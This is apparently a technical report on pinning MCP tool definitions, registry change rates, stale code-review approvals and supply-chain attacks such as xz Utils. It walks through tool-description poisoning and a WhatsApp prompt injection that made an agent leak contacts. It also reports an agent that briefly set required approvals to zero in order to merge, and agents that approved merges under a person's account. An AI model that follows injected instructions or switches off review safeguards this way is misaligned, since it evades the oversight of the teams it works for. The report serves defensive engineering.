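*Pinning* a tool definition means storing the approved text and refusing any other version until someone approves it. Both Invariant Labs and Rashidi recommend that clients do this with a hash. The client has to compare definitions before any part of a new tool list reaches the model. New tools need the same treatment as changed ones, because a new description can change how the model uses tools that the user has already approved.

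Whether a client detects a change to an approved tool depends on which fields it hashes. In a personal project, *hardened-mcp-server*, jkelly-dev1 tested this with real servers under the July 2026 revision. Hashing only what the approval dialog had shown caught one of eight changes. Eight changes are too few to estimate a rate for real servers, but the test shows that a dialog can leave out much of what the model receives. In Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification, a tool's fingerprint covers its description and schema but not its annotations, which are the maker's claims about how the tool behaves.

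The program also has to keep the stored text between sessions. If it took a new baseline at every start, it would accept the poisoned description from the WhatsApp demonstration as the original. MCP Hangar goes further and requires an administrator to decide whether to approve what the program first receives, instead of approving it automatically. The specification lets a server offer different tools depending on the user's access rights, so an administrator's list may differ from an employee's, and the stored record should note whose access produced it.

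*Tool Definition Pinning*, the documentation of one such program, notes that pinning can't help if the description was already harmful when the user first approved it. Pinning also doesn't cover what a tool returns. In a second experiment, Invariant Labs used no malicious server. The researchers sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions, and the agent read it through the genuine tool and leaked the user's contacts. This attack took more effort than the one through a description, but comparing definitions would not have detected it because none had changed.

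### Signed versions

*ETDI* uses signed tool definitions, which add the publisher's identity to this comparison. The client asks the user about every new version. It also asks again if the content changes but the version number doesn't, and records this as tampering. Each client can decide whether to allow an older version, warn about it or block it.

Blocking is safer here because an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an attacker could offer it in place of the repaired one.

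Signing does not detect hidden changes to the server's code. In the paper's example, the maker of an approved wallpaper tool changes it to search the user's documents for financial terms and upload what it finds. The paper also proposes having a separate program check each access against a policy. That program could stop a wallpaper tool from reading documents, but only if every access goes through the check.

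Signing can also use a central identity service, which can revoke a compromised maker's credentials. But signing needs many parties to cooperate. Makers have to sign their tools and protect their keys, and clients have to obtain the right public keys and verify the signatures. The developers of a single client can add pinning on their own. *ETDI* lists adoption, key management and the design of the new approval requests among its difficulties.

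### Gateways

A gateway between clients and MCP servers lets an organisation pin tool definitions once for everyone, even if the clients don't check for changes themselves. In MCP Hangar's design, the gateway checks each tool's hash against a list approved by an administrator. A new hash waits for a decision, and the organisation chooses whether the gateway only logs a mismatch, warns about it or blocks the tool. The designers considered a simple allow-or-deny choice too rigid for adoption. However, a gateway that only logs mismatches still passes the changed description to the model.

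A second open proposal, SEP-1763, would standardise how such programs inspect and alter MCP traffic. According to WorkOS's *MCP interceptors* (2026), it was still a draft in July 2026, but some production systems already used it.

A gateway covers only the traffic that passes through it, so an employee can bypass it by adding a server directly to their own client. A gateway also wouldn't have detected the blind copies in postmark-mcp, because the call that passed through it was correct and the server sent the extra copy afterward.

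### Fixed package versions

Users who run a server on their own machine can pin its package to one version. Archestra's *Pin your MCP server versions* contrasts an entry that names an exact version with one that asks for "latest", which makes the client run whatever version the registry offers at startup. With "latest", a maintainer can accidentally change the program a running agent uses, for instance by altering a tool's inputs in a routine release. A user who had approved postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 and pinned that version would have kept the harmless code.

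Docker applies a stricter form of this in its catalogue of MCP servers. The catalogue ties each server image, a packaged copy of the program, to one commit of the source code. A label on the image records that commit, so an approver can look up the source code for the image. But a user who starts the image under the tag "latest" still gets whichever image that tag points to, so the user has to pin the image's version as well.

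Pinning a tool to one version doesn't make it safe. The WhatsApp demonstration needed no new release because the program contained both descriptions from the start. An unchanged program can also download instructions or code while it runs. And a pinned version no longer receives security fixes automatically, so someone has to review new releases and update the approval.

When a server runs on its maker's machines, the user has no package version to pin. The user can still limit the damage from an unseen change by giving the server access only to data and accounts that the maker could misuse without serious harm. For example, the bookkeeper could give the invoice tool read access to one folder and no access to the email account. If the maker later adds a feature that emails invoices from that account, the feature will fail until the bookkeeper grants access, even if the client doesn't detect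 the changed definition.

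## Measuring how often tools change and planning rechecks

An organisation that pins its tools has to deal with an alert whenever one of them changes, so it needs to know how often tools change to plan for that work. Two studies from 2026 measured change in the official MCP registry, the public list of servers. A registry entry gives a server's name, a description of at most 100 characters, and the packages or network addresses through which clients reach the server. Entries leave out the tool definitions, so both studies measured changes to the listing rather than to the text that an agent's model reads.

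### The registry over 89 days

Bharti runs a program that copies the registry every four hours and saves the copy if anything has changed. The saved copies from 30 April to 28 July 2026 gave 120 observations over 88.6 days. In that time the registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers, and 19,099 different names appeared at least once. Bharti computed two hashes for every server in every copy, one of the whole entry and one of the description alone.

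Bharti measured monthly change by counting the servers present at a given moment whose hash differed at any point in the next 30 days, including those that later changed back. On average, 11.9% changed their entry and 3.3% changed their description. The figure for the whole entry looks fairly stable, since three groups of servers followed over separate 30-day periods gave 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. After 89 days the average was 19.1%, but this rests on the much smaller registry of early May.

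A small part of the registry made most of the changes. Three quarters of the servers never changed, while the most active 5% made 61% of all changes. New servers also changed more often than older ones. In a group that Bharti could follow for ten weeks from arrival, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. (One server observed for one day is one server-day.)

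The data cover a single registry for less than three months. They end on the day MCP's July revision came out, as *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) notes, so they would not include any burst of changes from makers adopting it.

### Why a daily rate overstates monthly change

In a typical interval between two observations, servers changed their entries at a rate of 1.47% a day. It is tempting to compound this into a monthly figure. If every server had a 1.47% chance of changing each day, whatever it had done before, the share that had changed after 30 days would be

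1 − 0.9853³⁰ ≈ 0.36.

That is three times the share Bharti measured. By day 89 the gap is wider still, at 73% against 19%.

The calculation overstates how many servers change because the same servers keep changing. If one server in 100 changes every day and the other 99 never do, the daily rate is 1%. Compounding that rate gives 26% after 30 days, but only 1% of the servers have changed. The effect is milder in the real registry, where the 15,805 changes Bharti counted came from only 4,652 servers.

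The daily rate is still the right figure for someone who handles each change as it appears, because multiplying it by the number of servers and days gives the number of changes. Someone who checks once a month needs the measured 30-day share, which is the share of servers with at least one change in that time.

### Rechecking the servers that change most

Although a few servers make most of the changes, a reviewer who saves time by rechecking only those with the busiest history could miss most of the servers that change later. Bharti ranked servers by the description changes they made in the first 44 days and selected the top 5%. This group included only 19.3% of the ranked servers that changed their description later. When the ranking used the first 60 days, the figure was 21.5%.

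Past changes help predict future ones. In a separate comparison of the two halves of the period, 13.8% of the servers that had changed their description in the first half did so again in the second, against 2.8% of the rest. But only about 5% of servers had any description change on record, or 50 in every 1,000. At these rates, about 7 of those 50 would change again, and about 27 of the other 950 would also change. Rechecking all 50 would therefore find 7 of the 34 servers with new changes, or about a fifth. Rechecking more servers adds little, because the rest have no recorded changes to rank them by.

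The ranking also can't include servers that joined the registry after it was drawn up, and these accounted for about half of all description changes. This is a serious gap for anyone who screens the whole registry, but it matters less to an organisation with a fixed list of approved servers, because it has no approvals to recheck for servers outside that list.

Bharti instead recommends rechecking a server whenever its hash differs from the one on record, and also rechecking the whole catalogue at regular intervals. The regular sweep limits how long any server can go unexamined. Checking N servers every C days takes N/C checks a day, or about 2,700 for the whole registry on a weekly cycle. Bharti owns a scanner that now works this way and so has a commercial interest, but the data behind the ranking result are public.

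### False alarms and late starts

Comparing hashes works only if the program that stores the hash and the program that checks it prepare the text the same way. Bharti's scanner judges each server's registry description and stores a hash of the text it judged. When Bharti compared these hashes with the current registry, 781 of 18,543 judgements appeared to be out of date. In 34 of those cases the description had not changed, and the hashes differed because only the scanner stripped whitespace before hashing.

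That is about one false alarm in every 23, and the same ones would recur at every check until someone corrected the script. RFC 8785's canonical form would not have prevented them, because it does not change spaces inside a text field. It is safest for the program that records approvals and the program that checks them to use the same code to prepare the text.

Of the 747 judgements that really were out of date, 379 were already out of date when they were made, because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. A human reviewer can make the same mistake by working from a saved page, which is a reason to compare the hash again at approval. These counts come from Bharti's own scanner, whose records are not public.

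### Differences between published versions

Kraishan downloaded the registry once, in August 2026, together with the record of every version published since September 2025. Of 21,643 servers, 8,900 had more than one version. Kraishan compared the descriptions, packages and remote addresses in each version with those in the next, making 37,160 comparisons.

Of these 8,900 servers, 51.1% changed at least one of the three. Kraishan calls a change silent if the identifiers stay the same while the meaning or destination changes, and 40.6% of the servers had at least one silent change. Every rewritten description counts as silent, whether the edit corrects spelling or describes a new purpose for the tool. Descriptions changed on 36.4% of the servers. Moving the remote address to a different host also counts as silent, and 370 servers (4.2%) did this. Clients that had already installed these servers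 received no notice of the move. Kraishan considers most of the moves routine.

The 51.1% figure isn't directly comparable with Bharti's 11.9% because it leaves out servers with only one version and covers up to eleven months. The 4,547 servers that changed make up 21% of the whole registry, close to Bharti's 19.1% after 89 days. This comparison is only rough because servers had been in the registry for different lengths of time.

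Both studies found that changes come early. Kraishan found that, among the servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was zero days, so at least half changed on the day they first appeared. An organisation that waits a few weeks before approving a new server will probably avoid many alerts. It should count those weeks from the day it first saw the server, since the registry replaces the publication date with every new version.

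### Whether change signals a security problem

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for text patterns that suggest security weaknesses. High-severity findings include accepting network connections without authentication. Among the 6,699 servers with several versions and scanned code, the odds of having a high-severity finding were 2.96 times as high for servers with silent changes as for those without.

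The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose 10% of the servers without silent changes had a finding. Their odds would be 0.10/0.90, or 0.11. Multiplying by 2.96 gives odds of 0.33, which corresponds to a probability of about 25%. In this example, an odds ratio of nearly three means that servers with silent changes are about two and a half times as likely to have a finding.

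The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 2.56 to 3.42, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged only 56% of them correct. For command injection, a high-severity weakness that lets an attacker run commands on the server, only 17% were correct. False alarms would make the ratio look smaller than it is if they were equally common in both groups, or larger if code that changes often sets off more of them. Kraishan measured accuracy for each type of weakness but not for each group, so it is unclear which applies.

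Even a perfect scanner couldn't establish whether frequent changes cause weaknesses. A large program has more code that could match the scanner's patterns, and it probably changes more often too. Kraishan found that servers with more code files had clearly higher odds of a finding, but the ratio of 2.96 isn't adjusted for size. Kraishan attributes both frequent changes and weak code to poorly run projects. The scan also covered the code at a single date, so it can't show whether a weakness arrived with a change or was there from the beginning. Finding a weakness also doesn't show that it has harmed anyone.

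Silent changes are easy to see in the registry, so they can still be a reason to read a server's code sooner, but they are poor evidence of an attack. The same scan found no instructions to the model hidden in the tool descriptions of any of the 14,353 servers, though its search patterns would miss disguised ones.

### Counting changes in the tools themselves

To see the descriptions that agents read, a researcher has to connect to each server and ask for its tools, and this often fails. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from those distributed as npm packages and tried each one once, without credentials. Of these, 48.8% completed the opening exchange, 13.3% needed credentials, and most of the rest never started. Liu and colleagues tested remote servers, which run on their makers' machines, every week, and the share that worked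 fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. A study of live tools can therefore easily describe only the better-maintained servers.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, measured how many new approvals pinning would require. They installed 604 releases of 39 server packages, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and compared the tool lists of successive releases. A client that pinned whole definitions would have needed 2,004 new approvals of existing tools, 807 because only the description or title had changed and 1,197 because the input schema had changed. The releases also added 907 new tools.

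Official reference servers needed 109 new approvals over 337 comparisons, or about one for every three releases, while popular third-party servers needed 1,895 over 228 comparisons, or about eight per release. These are counts of tools, but a reviewer could often settle many of them together. For example, one server for automating mobile phones added the same two inputs to 37 tools. Ameur and colleagues chose popular and official packages and sampled at most 20 releases of each, so their figures don't give a rate for MCP servers in general.

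Liu and colleagues found that makers had modified about a third of the initial tools by the latest version. In npm packages, the most common changes were rewritten tool descriptions and new tools. Changes to individual inputs were relatively more common in servers on the hosting platform Smithery. The text that steers the model is therefore among the parts that change most often.

Some changes in a tool's behavior don't appear in its definition. In *ProbeID* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues sent test requests to 59 tools on 16 servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools gave responses that differed from their recorded ones, even though the researchers had pinned the servers' versions. Such a change can be an improvement. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a database server, DBHub, whose version 0.22.2 let a call alter data in a supposedly read-only mode. Version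 0.22.6 refused the same call, although the schema hadn't changed.

PolicyLayer sells a feed of the changes it finds on live remote servers, which it says it contacts every hour, but its announcement gives no rate of change. None of these sources shows how fast live tool definitions change across a representative set of servers.

### The workload for 50 approved servers

An organisation with 50 approved servers can make a rough estimate from Bharti's registry figures. The table covers 30 days.

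| What the organisation counts | Measured rate | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Servers whose entry changed at least once | 11.9% in 30 days | 6 |
| Servers whose description changed at least once | 3.3% in 30 days | 1 or 2 |
| All changes to entries | 1.47% a day | 22 |
| All changes to descriptions | 2.04 per 1,000 servers a day | 3 |

A reviewer who checks once a month would find about six changed servers, compared with the 18 estimated by compounding. Responding to every change would mean handling about 22 alerts, probably more than half of them from two or three busy servers.

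The estimate assumes that the 50 servers resemble the registry as a whole and that the rates of May to July 2026 still hold. Approved servers are probably older than average, which would lower the numbers. At the rate Bharti measured for servers in their tenth week, 50 servers would produce about 10 alerts a month instead of 22. But a company that actively develops its server may publish more often than average. If servers change independently, between 2 and 10 of the 50 would have a changed entry in most months. That number would vary more if several servers came from the same publisher.

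The table also assumes that the organisation compares registry entries. If it pins tool definitions, as it should, the workload could be much larger. If each of the 50 servers had one new release a month, about 16 existing tools would need a new approval each month at the rate Ameur and colleagues found for official servers, and more than 400 at the rate for third-party servers. Reviewing each release as one item would limit this to at most 50 reviews a month. Because the range is so wide, the organisation would do better to count its own changes for a month or two before deciding how much staff time to set aside.

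A list of 50 is short enough to check in full, without ranking it by past behaviour. A program can compare every definition with its approved version each day, as well as before each use, and pass only the mismatches to a person. It should also compare any server that disappears from the registry and comes back. Bharti recorded 778 such returns. The entry had changed in 43 of them, and a check that only looked for the name would have missed those changes.

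A less frequent manual review can cover what the hashes leave out, such as changes in a server's code or ownership. Reviewing all 50 servers once a quarter means checking about four a week.

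## Keeping a code review valid through merge and release

Comparing tool definitions doesn't reveal a change in the code behind a tool. The tool maker's programmers are better placed to catch one because they can review each change before it reaches users. But a review covers the code as it stood at approval, and the software that users run can differ.

Suppose a programmer at the company that makes the invoice tool opens a pull request to pay small invoices automatically. It adds three lines, one of them a misspelt comment:

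```
# Pay small invoces automatically
if amount <= 500:
    pay(invoice)
```

A colleague reads the lines and approves them. The code can still change at five points before customers run it:

1. Someone pushes another commit to the branch that holds the new code.
2. The main branch, which will receive the code, changes.
3. Someone makes the merge by hand and adds something to it.
4. The automated tests run on a commit that a newer one has replaced.
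5. The company builds the release file from something other than the merged code.

### How often code changes after approval

*Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) examined 185,317 merged reviews from four open-source projects that used the review tool Phabricator. In 16% of reviews at FreeBSD, 19% at Blender, 22% at LLVM and 46% at Mozilla, the code's author uploaded a new version after a reviewer had accepted an earlier one. The researchers read a random sample of these updates and found that most either added the author's own improvements or resolved merge conflicts, which arise when two people edit the same lines.

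Phabricator leaves time for such updates because someone has to start each merge by hand. In the median review, the wait between acceptance and merge took up 29% to 63% of the total time, depending on the project. Projects in the study that use Gerrit, another review tool, leave less time for approved code to change because merging usually starts automatically. Most of their changes were merged within minutes of acceptance.

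*An Empirical Study on the Amount of Changes Required for Merge Request* (2025) reports higher figures for a different measure. It found that 66% to 73% of merge requests in four projects changed between submission and acceptance, and prompting such changes is the normal purpose of a review.

More recent data come from *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), a study of the repository of a three-person engineering team that Manji leads at a startup where AI agents write most of the code. During 2.7 weeks in autumn 2026, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests because the latest commit had changed. In 51 cases someone had rebased the branch (moved its commits onto a newer starting point) or otherwise overwritten its history. In 29 cases someone had merged the main branch into it, and in 26 someone had added new commits.

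These studies show that changes after approval are common, but none of them measured how many defects those changes introduced.

### Dismissing approvals after a new push

The simplest control is to cancel an approval when the code changes. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes an option to dismiss stale approvals, which is off until an administrator turns it on. GitHub records the diff (the added and removed lines) when a reviewer approves. If the diff later changes, GitHub removes the approval and blocks the merge until someone approves again.

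Dismissing approvals after new commits doesn't stop reviewers from approving their own code without anyone else reading it. A reviewer with write access can push a commit to the approved branch, lose their approval and approve again, since they didn't open the pull request. A second GitHub option, also off by default, requires someone other than the last pusher to approve the latest push.

The second option, used alone, leaves older approvals in place. GitHub presents it as a compromise for complex pull requests with many reviewers, who would otherwise all have to approve again. GitHub recommends dismissing stale approvals as the safer choice for teams worried that someone might slip unapproved code into an approved pull request.

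GitLab removes approvals from a merge request (its name for a pull request) by default when new changes arrive, according to its *Merge request approval settings*. A team can instead have GitLab remove only the approvals of code owners, the people responsible for particular files, when a commit changes their files. Another setting, off by default, stops anyone who has committed to a merge request from approving it.

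That last setting works poorly with rebases. The GitLab user request *Allow approvals to persist after rebase* reports that reviewers who rebase a branch lose the right to approve it, even though they wrote none of the code. GitLab also warns that the people who wrote the code may regain the right to approve it, because a rebase records whoever performed it as the new committer.

Dismissing an approval also takes time. In the bug report *Approved merge request can introduce extra unverified changes without requiring a re-approve*, a GitLab user reports that after they pushed a commit to an approved merge request, the old approval still counted for a few seconds and the merge button was available. This is a small time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A merge script can avoid it by naming the exact commit it expects to merge, as Manji's team did, so that the merge fails if the branch has changed.

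### Three policies on the same pushes

Suppose the invoice pull request has its approval when the author makes four pushes:

1. The author rebases the branch onto the latest main branch. There are no conflicts, and the three lines stay the same.
2. The author corrects "invoces", as the reviewer had asked.
3. The author changes 500 to 5000.
4. The author merges the main branch into the pull request's branch. Another team has changed the function `pay`, which used to queue a payment for the bookkeeper to confirm and now sends the money at once. The three lines again stay the same.

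The last two pushes are material changes. The table assumes that the reviewer approves again after each dismissal, before the next push.

| Push | Dismiss on every push | Dismiss only if the diff changed | Never dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harmless rebase | New approval | Approval stands | Approval stands |
| 2. Spelling | New approval | New approval | Approval stands |
| 3. Limit raised to 5000 | New approval | New approval | Approval stands |
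| 4. New version of `pay` | New approval | Approval stands | Approval stands |
| New approvals needed | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Material changes without a new approval | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If approvals are never dismissed, the company merges a limit of 5000 under an approval given for 500. Dismissing them only when the diff changes catches this edit and requires half as many new approvals as dismissing them on every push. It misses the new version of `pay` because that change came from outside the pull request.

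Dismissing approvals on every push requires a new approval after push 4, but the reviewer sees the same three lines as before and may well approve them again. A test that checks whether payments wait for confirmation is more likely to expose the problem. If the author makes all four pushes before the reviewer returns, both dismissal policies require only one new approval.

In Manji's figures, rebases, overwritten branches and merges from main caused 80 of the 106 dismissals, so a diff comparison could have avoided at most about three quarters of all dismissals. The actual number avoided would be smaller, because overwriting a branch can also change the code.

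### How each platform compares diffs

Gerrit follows the middle policy by default. Reviewers vote from −2 to +2 on each version of a change, and a +2 allows the merge. According to Gerrit's documentation, votes carry over to a new version only after a *trivial rebase*, which means that the commit message and the diff are the same, including the unchanged lines shown around each edit, and that Git resolved no conflicts. A −2, which blocks the merge, is an exception and stays in force across all versions until the reviewer changes it.

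Teams can loosen this rule with an optional condition that carries votes over if the new version changes the same files as the previous one. The approval of the invoice code would then still count after the change from 500 to 5000.

A trivial rebase can still break a program. In *Support copying of approvals on trivial rebase*, Edwin Kempin, who wrote the feature, gives the example of an author who swaps two commits so that the code uses a method before declaring it. Kempin accepted this risk because otherwise a small edit in the middle of a series would cause the approvals on every later change to lapse.

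GitLab compares versions with Git's patch-id, a hash of the diff. In GitLab's *Do not reset merge request approvals when doing a rebase*, a customer complained that merging the main branch into an approved branch sometimes resets approvals. The reply explained that changes from main can shift the approved lines enough to alter the patch-id. Git's patch-id command ignores spaces by default, but spaces carry meaning in languages such as Python, so a Python team should test whether changing an indent resets its approvals.

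Accounts conflict on whether GitHub compares diffs before dismissing an approval as stale. Its documentation describes such a comparison, but gives clicking "Update branch" as an example of something that changes the diff. Graphite's *dismiss-stale-approvals* (2024), an add-on that does compare diffs, says the built-in rule does not. One of Manji's engineers still had to reapprove unchanged diffs in autumn 2026. A team can test its own repository by rebasing an approved test branch without editing it and seeing whether the approval remains.

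### Approving subject to small fixes

Many reviewers approve a change with a comment like "fine once you fix the typo." If the approval stays valid after the edit, the author can fix the typo and merge without waiting, perhaps overnight, for a reviewer in another time zone. The Phabricator data give this practice some support, since most updates after acceptance were improvements or conflict fixes, and reviewers asked for further changes after accepting in only 1% to 4% of reviews.

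SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for protecting software against tampering, lists dismissing stale approvals as the remedy for code changed after review. Because of the lost productivity, an earlier version of its threat list did not require this. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends the setting on GitHub but rates its absence as low severity. OpenSSF's advice and rating for GitLab are the same.

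GitHub records an approval without the reviewer's conditions. In October 2026, one of Manji's engineers approved two pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both pull requests went into the main branch without the fix. An approval that remains valid after later edits also lets the author decide which edits are small, and an author can use that freedom to hide a harmful change.

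A reviewer who wants a fix can select "request changes" and approve once the fix arrives. This delays approval but adds little reading if the platform shows only what has changed since the version they read. The engineer in Manji's study described approving an unchanged diff again as "close to zero effort". Dismissing an approval therefore adds little work in that case, but the remark also suggests that reviewers check little when they re-approve an unchanged diff, so it makes sense not to ask for another approval when nothing has changed.

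### Changes in the main branch and in the merge

GitHub computes a pull request's diff from the merge base, the last commit that its branch and the target branch have in common. If the merge base moves, the same final commit can produce a different diff. In June 2023 GitHub announced three changes to what it means for a pull request to be approved, the first of which addressed this problem:

- The option to dismiss stale approvals now also applies when the merge base changes after a review. In most cases the approval survives if this introduces no new changes.
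- GitHub rejects a merge that someone has made on their own computer if its contents differ from the merge GitHub would have made. Previously, a person could add unreviewed code to the merge itself, and GitHub accepted it as long as the merge named the right parent commits.
- An approval counts only for the pull request on which the reviewer gave it. Previously, GitHub added up approvals from separate pull requests that pointed to the same commit and target branch, so code could go in although no single pull request had enough approvals.

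The check on hand-made merges works only if the team has turned on stale dismissal or the last-push rule.

These changes don't show whether the approved code works with the current main branch. GitHub can require a branch to be up to date with main before its tests count, and does so by default once a team requires tests. On a busy project, each merge then forces everyone else to update and test again. A merge queue avoids this by testing each pull request together with the latest main branch and the pull requests ahead of it. Either method would test the three invoice lines with the new version of `pay`.

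### Tests on replaced commits

A passing test is valid only for the commit on which it ran. Manji turned this into a check that any team can run on its past merges. Let h be the last commit on the branch and t the time of the merge. The merge passes if both conditions hold:

- Someone other than the author approved h before t, and nobody has withdrawn or replaced that approval.
- The most recent run of the required test on h that began before t also succeeded and finished before t.

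In the repository's first ten weeks, when administrators could merge without approval, 103 of 391 merges passed. After the team began enforcing its rules on everyone, all 263 merges into the main branch passed.

The check also found two kinds of failure that did not appear in the ordinary history. On 1 October the team had suspended its rules during an emergency, which left its merge script as the only safeguard. The script read a pull request's overall status instead of the required test on its latest commit, and merged four pull requests and recorded them as having passed. Three had failed the test, and no test run had started for the fourth before it was merged.

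Two weeks later an agent merged a stack of eight pull requests, each built on the branch of the one below. An engineer had approved all eight. Starting from the top, the agent merged seven of them in 58 seconds, each into the branch below. Each merge added a commit to the next pull request, so six of the seven were merged with approvals for older commits. Tests on the new commits started only 8 to 11 minutes later.

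GitHub allowed this because the team had protected only its main and production branches. When the combined change, 1,325 lines in 56 files, reached the main branch, GitHub required a new approval and test run. All six late tests also passed, so no faulty code got through in this way. The records can't show whether the engineer read the combined change as closely as its parts.

Teams should also check what their platform accepts as a pass. GitHub counts a skipped required test as a pass when deciding whether a change can merge. Any person or program with write access can set a test's status, unless the team specifies which app must report it.

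### Which protections are off by default

The table lists the defaults in the platforms' current documentation. The GitLab settings require a paid plan.

| Platform | Protection | Default |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Dismiss approvals when the diff changes | Off |
| GitHub | Require someone else to approve the last push | Off |
| GitHub | Reject hand-made merges that differ from GitHub's | Off until one of the two settings above is on |
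| GitHub | Apply the rules to administrators | Off |
| GitLab | Remove approvals when the code changes | On |
| GitLab | Stop people who added commits from approving | Off |
| GitLab | Stop users from overriding approval rules on a single merge request | Off |
| Gerrit | Discard approvals when the code changes | On, except after a trivial rebase |
| Gerrit | Ignore approval by whoever uploaded the latest version | Off |

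An administrator can also switch a protection off briefly. SLSA describes an attacker who removes a rule, pushes a change and then restores the rule to hide what they did. In Manji's repository, an agent ran a script that set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. SLSA recommends setting such rules for the whole organisation, so that the administrator of a single repository can't change them.

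### Coding agents that push after review

Coding agents make late commits easy to request. Since August 2025, GitHub's agent Copilot has changed a pull request only when someone with write access mentions it in a comment, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025). Blockchain News reports that since 24 March 2026 Copilot has pushed the requested changes to the existing pull request's branch instead of opening a separate pull request. If a reviewer approves a pull request and then asks Copilot to fix a typo, Copilot can therefore add a commit after the approval. The old approval also covers that commit unless the team has turned on one of GitHub's two options.

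According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, people who ask Copilot to write a pull request can't supply a required approval for it themselves. By default, automated workflows such as tests also don't run on Copilot's pushes until a person approves them, because the workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to let these workflows run without approval to get test results faster, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).

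GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduced an option, off by default, that lets Copilot's approval count toward the required number of approvals. New commits cancel that approval. Copilot can quickly give a new one, but that adds no human judgement. Reviews by agents alone are already common in the popular projects that *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers, where agents were the only reviewers of 7,625 of the 12,975 agent-written pull requests with any recorded review.

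Rules for Copilot don't help when an agent uses a person's account. In Manji's repository, the only approval for 71 of the 263 merges into the protected main branch came from an agent using Manji's account. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals of the right commit, and Manji kept no record of which decisions a person had made. Manji suggests giving agents their own accounts and requiring approval from a code owner on a list that contains only people.

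An agent may also change code when asked only to rebase it. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a bug-fixing benchmark, used agents to rebase old patches that no longer fitted the surrounding code. Researchers checked 50 of the accepted results by hand and found four materially changed, though at least one of those still applied the same fix. These patches were harder to rebase than most, and a sample of 50 is consistent with a true share from 2% to 19%. After an agent rebases code, a team should compare the diffs instead of relying on the agent's description of what it did.

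### From merged source to shipped file

Users usually install a file built from the main branch, and that file can differ from what the reviewer approved even if the branch matches it exactly. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* therefore separates source integrity, which includes keeping the code unmodified after it is accepted, from build integrity, which means building the package from the correct, unmodified source. In one of SLSA's examples, an attacker altered the build system of Webmin, a server management program, to use source files that didn't match the repository.

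The best-known recent case involves xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. On 29 March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund reported a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, which he had found while investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. A maintainer using the name Jia Tan, who had spent more than two years earning the project's trust, had published both versions.

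The public repository contained harmful code hidden in what looked like damaged or compressed test data. Jia Tan put the build script that activated it in the release archive but not in the repository. When a Linux distribution built the package from the archive, the script extracted the hidden code and put it into the compression library. On some systems, the remote login program loads that library, and there the backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands.

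Someone who read every commit in the repository would have missed the script. Comparing the archive with the repository would have shown an extra file, but such archives routinely contain generated build files that the repository lacks, so the difference would not have looked suspicious. Freund found the backdoor before it had spread much beyond test versions of Linux distributions.

A build is *reproducible* if anyone who uses the same source, tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Independent people can then build the program and compare their file's hash with that of the published file. This would expose a build system that, like Webmin's, secretly uses different source files. It would not have exposed the xz backdoor if everyone had started from the release archive, because they would all have built the same backdoored program. The check therefore has to start from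 the reviewed commit and include building the archive.

*Provenance* is a record of how a file was produced, including the source repository, the commit and the build system. SLSA sets three levels for it. The first requires a record, the second also requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third also requires the service to keep its signing key out of reach of the build steps. Before a file is installed, a program called a verifier compares the record with what the user expects. In an example from SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, an attacker copies a project, changes the code and requests a build from the altered copy. The build service records where the code came from, and the verifier rejects the file because the source isn't the official repository.

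If xz users had accepted only archives that a build service had made from the public repository, Jia Tan couldn't have added the script to the archive without also committing it to the repository. But Jia Tan was a maintainer and could have committed it, and the provenance would then have been accurate. At their highest level, SLSA's *Source* requirements address this by requiring two trusted people to review every change to a protected branch. That makes an attack harder but wouldn't necessarily have stopped this one, because Jia Tan could have been one of the two trusted people, and the other would have had to recognise harmful code inside a test file.

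A provenance record is only as reliable as the build service that signs it. If a build is reproducible, rebuilding it independently can reveal that the service has been compromised. Neither method detects harmful code that reviewers approved.

To connect a release to its review, a team also has to match the commit in the provenance with the commit in the approval. These often differ even when nothing has gone wrong. For example, a squash merge combines all of a pull request's commits into a new one with its own hash, so the release record lists a hash that no reviewer saw. The team should keep the pull request's final commit, the resulting commit on the main branch and the hash of the shipped file together, so that an auditor can trace the file back to the approved code.

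## Finding out which model version is being served

A software team can trace a shipped file back to the code a reviewer approved, but customers of a hosted model can't, because the provider keeps the files. Suppose the company behind the invoice tool uses a hosted model to read scanned invoices. A manager reads the provider's safety report, has a colleague run 200 old invoices through the model, and approves it. The results depended on everything that shaped the model's answers that day, but the approval record may contain little more than the model's name.

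### What can change under one name

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort the changes into three layers. The model layer contains the weights and the numerical precision at which they run. The system layer includes a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's request), safety filters, search components, routing and a limit on computation per answer. At the surface layer, a provider's chatbot may differ from its API, which other companies' programs use to call the model.

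A snapshot name fixes only part of this.

| What can change | Example | Does a snapshot name fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider trains the model further | Yes, if the provider keeps its promise |
| Numerical precision | A host stores each weight in fewer bits | Not across hosts |
| System prompt and default settings | A product tells the model to keep answers short | Only the parts the customer supplies |
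| Safety filters | A filter starts to decline more requests | No |
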